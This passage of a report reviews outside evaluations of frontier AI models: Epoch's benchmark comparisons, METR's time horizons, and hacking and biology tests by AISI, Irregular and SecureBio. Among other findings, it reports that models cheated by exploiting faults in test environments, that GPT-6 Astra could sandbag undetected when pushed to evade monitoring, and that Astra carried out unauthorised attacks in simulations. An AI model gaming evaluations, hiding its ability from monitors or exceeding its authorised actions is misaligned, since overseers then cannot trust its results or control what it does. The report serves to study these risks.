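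## Epoch AI's own benchmark runs of 2025 models

Epoch AI reviews developers' biology tests and also runs its own tests of released models in science, mathematics and programming. None of the 2025 runs it describes directly measured a dangerous capability.

Epoch's results are still relevant to developers' claims about whether their models are dangerous. OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25% on a mathematics test, but Epoch measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released. A developer's published score can therefore describe a different model from the one it sells. Comparing biology safeguards with Epoch's index of general ability also shows that, across companies in 2025, the most capable models did not have the strongest safeguards.

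### What Epoch runs, and how

Epoch AI lists five benchmarks that it runs itself. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, some in biology. MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and FrontierMath are mathematics tests of increasing difficulty, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix realistic faults in software. Some of these skills would help an attacker, but none of the five tests includes a dangerous task.

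Epoch tests every model under the same documented conditions. It adds no system prompt of its own, keeps the developer's default settings, and runs most models on GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME 16 times to average out random variation. It also publishes code very close to what it ran and, for several tests, a full record of the model's answers. Outsiders can therefore find out why a model got questions wrong, which developers' system cards rarely allow.

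Epoch reports only on models it can run itself, so it has no results for models a company uses only internally. It also warns that some benchmark questions may have been in a model's training data, and that small changes in the prompt can change a score considerably. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond and Epoch measured 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones.

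Gaps that large seem unusual. Epoch AI compared published GPQA scores with its own for eight models, one per company, and found no statistically significant differences. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch measured 84.5%. The figures were 86.4% and 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 87.5% and 87% for Grok 4. Given Epoch's margins of error, a company would have had to overstate its score by roughly four to six points for the difference to be significant, so the comparison rules out only gross exaggeration on this one test.

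### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished math problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing it. On a livestream, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said o3 had scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let it use a lot of computing on each problem. The Decoder gives the figure as 25.2%.

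Epoch published its own result for the released o3 model on 18 April 2025, two days after the launch. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scored 10% at both medium and high reasoning effort. The smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released the same day as o3, scored 19% at medium effort and 17% at high.

The leap Chen described almost disappears when only released models are compared. On the same problems, the released o3 was hardly better than o1, which was already on sale when he spoke. Epoch measured 9% for o1 and 11% for o3-mini. Chen's 2% came from an earlier version of the problem set, so it does not contradict Epoch's 9% for o1.

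Chance can't explain the gap between 25% and 10%, because with a few hundred problems it would typically move either score by only two or three points. Epoch, quoted by BusinessGhana, suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work), more computing power, or a different set of problems.

The change of problems may explain part of the drop in o3's score, but probably not all of it. Epoch thought OpenAI might have used the 180 problems available in November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed every one of the 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, which is higher than Epoch's result.

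OpenAI had also changed the model. It confirmed to ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on abstract puzzles, that the released o3 was different from the preview the foundation had evaluated in December. ARC Prize said that every released version also used less computing than the preview. Lifting a limit on computing had raised the preview's score on the puzzles from 76% to 88%.

In Epoch's runs, o3 did no better on FrontierMath at high effort than at medium, which suggests that a modest increase in computing would not have closed the gap, though a far larger one might have. Outsiders can't separate the effects of the computing, the model and the scaffold because they can't rerun the December version. The most likely explanation is some combination of the three, with a small contribution from the problem set.

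OpenAI's December figure may still have been accurate for the model Chen was describing, and he mentioned the computing settings. But it was a poor guide to the performance customers would get in April. In Epoch's runs, GPT-5 reached that level in August 2025, scoring 25% at medium effort and 27% at high.

FrontierMath was close to saturation by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on its main set of problems and 88% on the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That month, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 both come from the uncorrected version. Correct answers would have been marked wrong where the answer key was wrong, so both scores may be somewhat too low.

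### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the benchmark on which Epoch's results contradicted OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI also had the solutions to all but 50 problems, which Epoch was setting aside so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen.

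Epoch was slow to disclose this. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Even then, Epoch did not mention who owned the problems or had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch has since acknowledged that it should have been more open.

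The Decoder reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot verify that OpenAI kept to it, but Epoch's low score for o3 is mild evidence that it did, because a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored well above 10%. The 50 reserved problems allow a more direct check, but a weak one for a model at o3's level, which would solve about five of them and could easily solve two or eight by luck.

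OpenAI's ownership of the problems also limits who can check Epoch's results. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Another group would therefore need OpenAI's consent to repeat the full o3 test, even though it would be checking OpenAI's own claim.

*AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) describes Epoch as a nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind Epoch's index of general ability, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this and adds that the index is Epoch's own product, to which it holds full rights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore both paid for parts of Epoch's work, and Epoch ranks both companies'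 models. The o3 result is the best evidence that funding does not determine what Epoch publishes, since it embarrassed OpenAI within days of a major launch.

### When the tested model is not the released model

For a danger claim, it matters which version was stronger. If a developer tests a stronger version than it releases and finds it below a threshold, the finding should cover the weaker product too. If OpenAI had placed the December version of o3 below High in biology, the April version's lower score in mathematics would be no cause for concern.

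It is more worrying when a safety test uses a weaker version of a model than the one released, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's acquisition trial for Claude Sonnet 4 and SecureBio's helpful-only tests of GPT-5. Companies also update models without changing their names. The March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro score 144.9, 142.6 and 146.2 on Epoch AI's index. Those differences are within the margin of error, but safety results for the March version would not automatically apply to the June version.

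Extra computing can also make a product more capable in use than it was in the developer's tests. If computing explains much of the FrontierMath gap, a biology test at ordinary settings might understate what a well-funded user could get from the same model. But the effect may be smaller in biology. A model can often check a mathematical answer by running a program, which Epoch's set-up allows, whereas the only sure way to check advice about a failed cell culture is to repeat the experiment.

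Safeguards can make a released model look weaker than it is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators struggled to benchmark Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its filters flagged a request made through the API, the model refused to answer. The evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general test, so the choice could change that score by at most eight points. It would matter far more on a virology test. Nobody could independently test Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

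A company also has reason to publish the highest score it can get when advertising a model, but benefits from a low score when arguing that the same model is below a danger threshold. If the launch announcement gives a higher score than the safety report, readers may want to check whether both tested the same version with the same tools and amount of computing.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks into one scale

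Individual tests saturate within a few years, as FrontierMath did, so they can't be used to compare models released far apart. Epoch makes these comparisons with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for general ability. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, using scores reported by developers and other testers as well as Epoch's own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, likens it to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

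The method relies on overlap. If two models never took the same test, but both shared some tests with a third model, their results can still be placed on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three together by finding the values that best fit the scores in its collection. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating.

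Epoch's example uses WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). Putting the values for o3 and GPT-5 into the formula shows what a 2.9-point gap on the index means.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 147.1 (o3) | Expected score at 150.0 (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 53% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 59% | 72% |

On the fitted curve, the same gap corresponds to a difference of six percentage points on one test and 13 on the other. A model's actual score on any one test can be well above or below the predicted score.

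Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low rating despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would inflate their ratings. Because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, a model's rating can change even if it isn't retested.

### Whether safeguards followed general ability

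If the companies had all applied the same standard of danger, and general ability were a good guide to danger in biology, the models with stronger safeguards should have the highest ECI scores. The table lists models from spring and summer 2025 in order of ECI score, with Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

| Model | ECI | Range | Developer's position on biology at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 139.3–147.4 | ASL-3 not needed |
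| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 140.4–148.8 | ASL-3 protections, because the threshold could not be ruled out |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | 144.9 | 142.0–151.6 | No critical capability level reached |
| o3 | 147.1 | 144.4–153.0 | Below High |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fixed point of the scale | Treated as High, as a precaution |

No single cut-off on the index fits the developers' threshold decisions. Any cut-off low enough to include Claude Opus 4 also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which Google and OpenAI had placed below their thresholds. A cut-off that includes only GPT-5 leaves out Opus 4. Within each company, the order does fit the decisions, with Opus 4 above Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 above o3.

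The ranges overlap so much that Opus 4 might have been as capable as o3. That would still be evidence against a common cut-off, because two equally capable models would have been treated differently. The order of the middle models also changes between editions of the index. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was two points above o3 in an earlier edition but is about a point below it in the later one. Opus 4 is below both in both editions.

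This pattern fits the earlier explanation that Anthropic required more evidence of safety than OpenAI did. But the index isn't enough to confirm it, because Opus 4 might have been unusually strong in biology for its general ability. The virology scores show some sign of that. Claude Opus 4.1 has about the same VCT score as o3, although its ECI of 144.3 is almost three points lower.

OpenAI's models are a clearer example of why a general score can't establish whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. From o3 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 2.9 points and the FrontierMath score at high effort rose from 10% to 27%, but the score on VCT, a virology test, barely changed.

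Over longer periods, general ability is a better guide. o1's ECI is more than 13 points above GPT-4o's, and o1 also beat far more of the virologists on the VCT. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields, but says the reason is unclear. It suggests that companies may work on each field more or less separately and make sure every release improves in many of them. If so, a company could break this correlation by leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training, or by giving a model extra training in the life sciences, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind.

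A separate index for biology would avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for biology. SecureBio later built a biology index using the same method. For the cybersecurity index, Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost none on that subject.

The general index is better suited to thresholds on automated AI research, which address the worry that AI progress will speed up. The Rosetta Stone paper proposes using the index to detect such an acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety evaluations, reports that the company used its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview, with a mix of internal and external benchmarks. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's trend with Epoch's, but they can't recalculate any part that depends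 on benchmarks Anthropic has not published.

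## Autonomy and hacking: repeated measurements outside biology

OpenAI's framework also sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). In April 2025, OpenAI rated o3 below High in both, as it did in biology. Outside groups have since measured OpenAI's models several times in both fields, and their results mostly agree with its ratings. METR raised its estimate of the length of task o3 can complete by roughly 30%, far too small a change to suggest that o3 is a capable researcher. In hacking, outside scores rose steeply between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's rating went from below High to Critical.

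### What a time horizon measures

METR tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually works several times faster than a person would.

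METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR sets the length by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as:

expected success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the expected success rate is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

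GPT-5's results varied widely around the average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon probably overstates how much of a company's research a model could take over. The people METR pays to do the tasks average about five years' experience, but they don't know the code or project, so they take longer than an employee who does. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

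### Whether the new estimate for o3 changes anything

METR first tested early versions of o3 over 15 days before the model's release. According to OpenAI's summary in the o3 card, METR estimated a horizon of about an hour and a half, longer than for any public model and above what METR had projected from earlier progress. METR still did not think the results indicated a significant catastrophic risk. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR cautioned that it had used only simple software to run the model as an agent and that more effort would probably raise the scores.

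In January 2026, nine months after o3's release, METR (2026) raised its estimate for the model from 94 minutes (interval 48 to 165) to 121 minutes (interval 74 to 201). Each estimate lies well within the other's interval.

METR had expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed. METR ran o3 on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software, so readers can see which change mattered.

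| Tasks | METR's old software | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Expanded set | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks account for the increase. On the original tasks, o3 did slightly worse with Inspect than with the old software. The January result is therefore not a test of METR's warning that better elicitation could improve o3's performance.

The new estimate may also be a little high. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A full 20% cut would put o3 at about 97 minutes. METR's paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives around 110 minutes. All these figures are compatible with a horizon of one and a half to two hours.

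No value in that range changes METR's first judgment. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and still considered the model a low-risk improvement. METR (2025) made that assessment before the model's release, and it covered two risks: automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. The comparison shows that METR has been consistent, but it can't show that METR was right, because the same group made both judgments.

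A bigger weakness of the o3 assessment was that METR had little way to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there. When METR tested GPT-5 before release that summer, it also used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading.

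OpenAI's finding that o3 was below High in self-improvement also stands. OpenAI compared o3 with a competent research assistant who can work independently. In OpenAI's tests before release, o3 was nearly perfect on coding questions from job interviews, and a helpful-only version resolved 71% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It did much worse on longer, more open-ended work. It scored 18% on PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce published AI research from scratch, five points below the older o1. It earned $86,100 on a set of real freelance programming jobs worth $453,800.

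OpenAI notes that real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, roughly 80 times o3's horizon of 121 minutes on the January estimate. The increase from 94 to 121 minutes barely narrows that gap. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, an increase of this size would take between one and two and a half months.

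OpenAI did not publish the scores at which it would have rated o3 High in self-improvement. That matters less here than it did in biology, because results on both METR's tasks and OpenAI's indicated that o3 was far from able to do research on its own.

The same January update changed GPT-5's horizon much more, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR says its estimates depend somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that mix is least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others.

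### GPT-5.6 Sol at the limit of the measure

By June 2026, METR could no longer measure a usable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported three estimates from the same test runs, each using a different way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
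| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It had caught o3 doing this in about 1% of attempts overall, but in 5 of 24 attempts on one test. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software.

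Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which probably understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

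The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR had already warned in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It considers none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion is plausible, but it is a weaker outside check than METR's o3 result because some of the evidence came from the company under review. The comparison with competitors is also reassuring only if they are well below the threshold.

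OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR published its findings on 26 June but did not say whether it had tested the model before release. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says both understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

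METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some grounds for this concern. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in tests without being caught, though OpenAI found it better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

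### Hacking from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Before o3's release, the security company Pattern Labs tested early versions and the launch candidate on hacking challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

OpenAI's own tests before release supported the same conclusion. OpenAI put o3 in two simulated computer networks and gave it an attacker's goal. o3 failed in both, even with hints, and succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution. It did better on separate hacking puzzles, solving 59% of the professional-level ones when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI judged this performance too weak for a High rating but didn't say what would have been enough. Still, o3's failures in both networks and its zero on Pattern Labs' hard challenges make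 a rating below High credible. As in biology, OpenAI published no findings from the US and UK government institutes, which also tested o3's hacking ability before release.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to its system card, the rating was a precaution.

AISI's results that spring suggest the precaution was reasonable. AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels and simulations of longer attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average success rates on the expert-level tasks.

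| Model | Success rate on expert-level tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also the first two models to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences, so the result does not show that either model could defeat a security team. But OpenAI had based o3's rating partly on its failure to complete attacks in simulated networks, and a year later two companies had models that could complete one.

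AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls that model a step up from earlier ones. AISI published its results for both models after the companies had announced the models, though it may have run the tests before then.

AISI also tracks a time horizon for hacking, using a stricter success rate of 80%. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the revised trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as unsure whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

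OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to the system card, this means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level even for use inside the company. In August, before settling on the rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

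Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores in the same three categories the company used for o3, but does not say whether the tests took place before release.

| Type of challenge | o3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Simulated network attacks | 29% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 29% | 85% | 100% |

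The o3 scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Pattern Labs described 36 challenges in 2025, while Irregular used 22 for Astra, so the challenges must have changed. If the company dropped the easiest ones, the table understates the progress since o3. That could also explain why the scores for avoiding detection look flat, although models may not have improved at it.

These challenges were too easy to separate the two 2026 models well. Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses current commercial and open-source products with no deliberately planted flaws, showed a larger difference. Of the test's 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. On longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6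 Sol.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Neither model solved any challenge in Elite, FrontierCyber's highest tier. Irregular's assessment is slightly milder than OpenAI's. The two are compatible if a system can be "well-protected" without being fully hardened, and OpenAI may have had stronger evidence from its own tests. OpenAI did not play down the danger, since it rated its model as more dangerous than the outside results alone would clearly require.

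OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its assigned work. But on 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Different test scenarios might explain the disagreement. The disagreement does not affect the Critical rating, which depends on what Astra can do rather than on how often it oversteps its instructions.

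### Why hacking results are easier to compare with a rating

A hacking test can closely resemble the activity the threshold describes. An attack on a computer network happens entirely on computers, so a tester can build a realistic network, give the model a goal and see whether the model achieves it. FrontierCyber's targets are real products. If a model exploits an unknown flaw in one of them, testers have observed the ability directly and don't have to infer it from a written answer.

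In biology, testers mostly have only a model's written answers to judge, while the High threshold concerns what a novice could do with those answers. But OpenAI's explanation of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity describes a model that works without step-by-step guidance. Testers can therefore measure much of this ability without recruiting people to use the model. They can also repeat an attempt dozens of times and check the results by computer.

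AI research falls somewhere between the two. METR's tasks are real programming and machine learning work, but most are much shorter and tidier than a research project. That difference matters a great deal for a model that can do 11 hours of work, or perhaps 71, but it hardly mattered for o3 because the gap between a two-hour task and a month of research was so wide.

People can still disagree about the rating after hacking tests, because OpenAI's explanation of Critical does not specify how many systems count as "many" or what makes one well-protected.

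The scores themselves depend on choices that developers and outsiders can make differently. AISI has found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so the scoring problem that METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol may arise there too. Compute budgets also affect scores, and may have done so for o3 on FrontierMath. AISI has shown that giving a model more compute changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be improving.

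## SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In 2026, SecureBio tested four of OpenAI's flagship models before release: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. All four far outscored human experts on its biology tests, and its results don't contradict the High ratings OpenAI gave the last three. Its most useful finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing one hazardous task. OpenAI fixed this problem before launch. A group testing only the public product would have missed it because the product's filters hid it.

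### What the four models scored

SecureBio no longer relies on the original Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) alone. It says that its revised version, VCT-v2, makes it harder to pick the right answer without the relevant knowledge. It also uses the three other tests it had run on GPT-5. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test focuses on viruses that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that every molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology has 96 questions that the model answers in its own words, and a rubric lists the points that each answer must and must not contain. SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, writes in a contribution to Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts score below 15% on this test.

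| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | About 22% | 52.0% | About 54% | 57.8% | About 61% |
| VCT-v2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 57.7% | About 61% |
| Human pathogens | About 31% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% | Slightly higher |
| Molecular biology | About 32% | 56.2% | About 60% | Not reported | Lower |
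| World-Class Biology | Below 15% | 53.2% | About 68% | 59.2% | Lower |

OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for these tests, and the scores leave out any questions that a model refused.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to beat every virologist who had taken the VCT. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on the other three tests, except for one person who had answered just two questions on World-Class Biology.

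The VCT score rose with each model, but scores on the other tests did not rise steadily. SecureBio concluded that the changes in GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed, with no distinct step up in biology. Its three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on the VCT equals about ten of the 322 questions. The gain was almost the same on VCT-v2. If the two versions are otherwise about equally hard, this suggests that shortcuts contributed little to either model's VCT score.

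Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the way SecureBio runs a test can affect scores as much. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model at 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which would therefore be at about 59%. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2% in April. The released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have run it with different software. This difference of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores is twice as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on the VCT.

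GPT-6 Astra's score on the same test also changed when OpenAI corrected it from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the original run used web search, while the runs of the models it was compared with did not. The correction widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from six points to more than eight.

SecureBio also gives models longer tasks that involve software tools. In ReproBAIT, a model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In September, OpenAI reported SecureBio's figures as 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83% for a helpful-only GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore 1 point above the June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 points above the September figure.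 The September comparison is more reliable because it uses the same six tasks for both models.

Human experts are no longer a useful baseline for these knowledge tests. Models can still score higher on the VCT, but once a model beats every virologist, a higher score cannot show that it has passed another human level. Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI work until he left for the research organisation RAND, adds that experts cannot write reliable answer keys for models that know more than they do. He proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments, which would then provide the correct answers. He acknowledges that this would not work for judging a new idea or theory, because its value may take years to become clear.

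### How the findings compare with OpenAI's ratings

SecureBio reports models' abilities but does not place the models on OpenAI's scale. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published four tests related to the High threshold, each with an indicative threshold. It judged that the model exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds and treated it as High as a precaution, adding that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches High.

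In November, OpenAI said without qualification that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold. SecureBio had found no step change between the two models, and thezvi notes that scores on OpenAI's own High-level tests had fallen slightly. If OpenAI meant the November wording as a stronger claim, the reason probably wasn't a measured jump in ability.

The thresholds also bear on the dispute over o3. OpenAI now sets its VCT threshold at 31%, an estimate of what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. If OpenAI had applied this threshold in April 2025, o3's 43.8% would have counted as evidence for High, though only as one test among several.

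SecureBio's knowledge tests provide little evidence about whether a model has reached Critical. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on four design and prediction tasks, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments, much as Donoughe recommends. In one, the model had to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. The better of two versions scored 0.45, against a provisional threshold of 0.75. Astra also scored below the thresholds on the other three tasks. OpenAI set these thresholds with help from 14 outside experts and says they are difficult to set, so they may change.

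For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas from a version without safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. But the Critical threshold partly concerns what a model could do for an expert, who would ask better questions, so the exercise is only modest evidence that the model is below Critical.

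Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. When a subject became dangerous, the model usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would limit how much the model helped novices, but that it could still give an experienced person research directions and point out obstacles. This help to experienced people was SecureBio's main worry, and it fits neither of OpenAI's levels well. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study not yet published. In another, it misread a paper and repeated the mistake until the scientist pointed it out.

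SecureBio concluded that AI help for experts planning sophisticated work remained a serious concern. It later found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts "meaningful" uplift on tasks with both medical and harmful uses, though the experts still had to supply judgment.

OpenAI's High rating is about help to novices, and its Critical rating, where experts are concerned, requires a new threat. Substantial help to an expert with a known threat falls between the two. OpenAI's discarded Medium rating covered this case. SecureBio's finding can therefore be correct and important without showing that either rating should change.

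### Three ways to count a refusal

Refusals barely affected GPT-5.5's scores, since it refused none of the VCT questions and about 5% of the World-Class Biology questions. Other models are much harder to score because they refuse more often, especially Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test.

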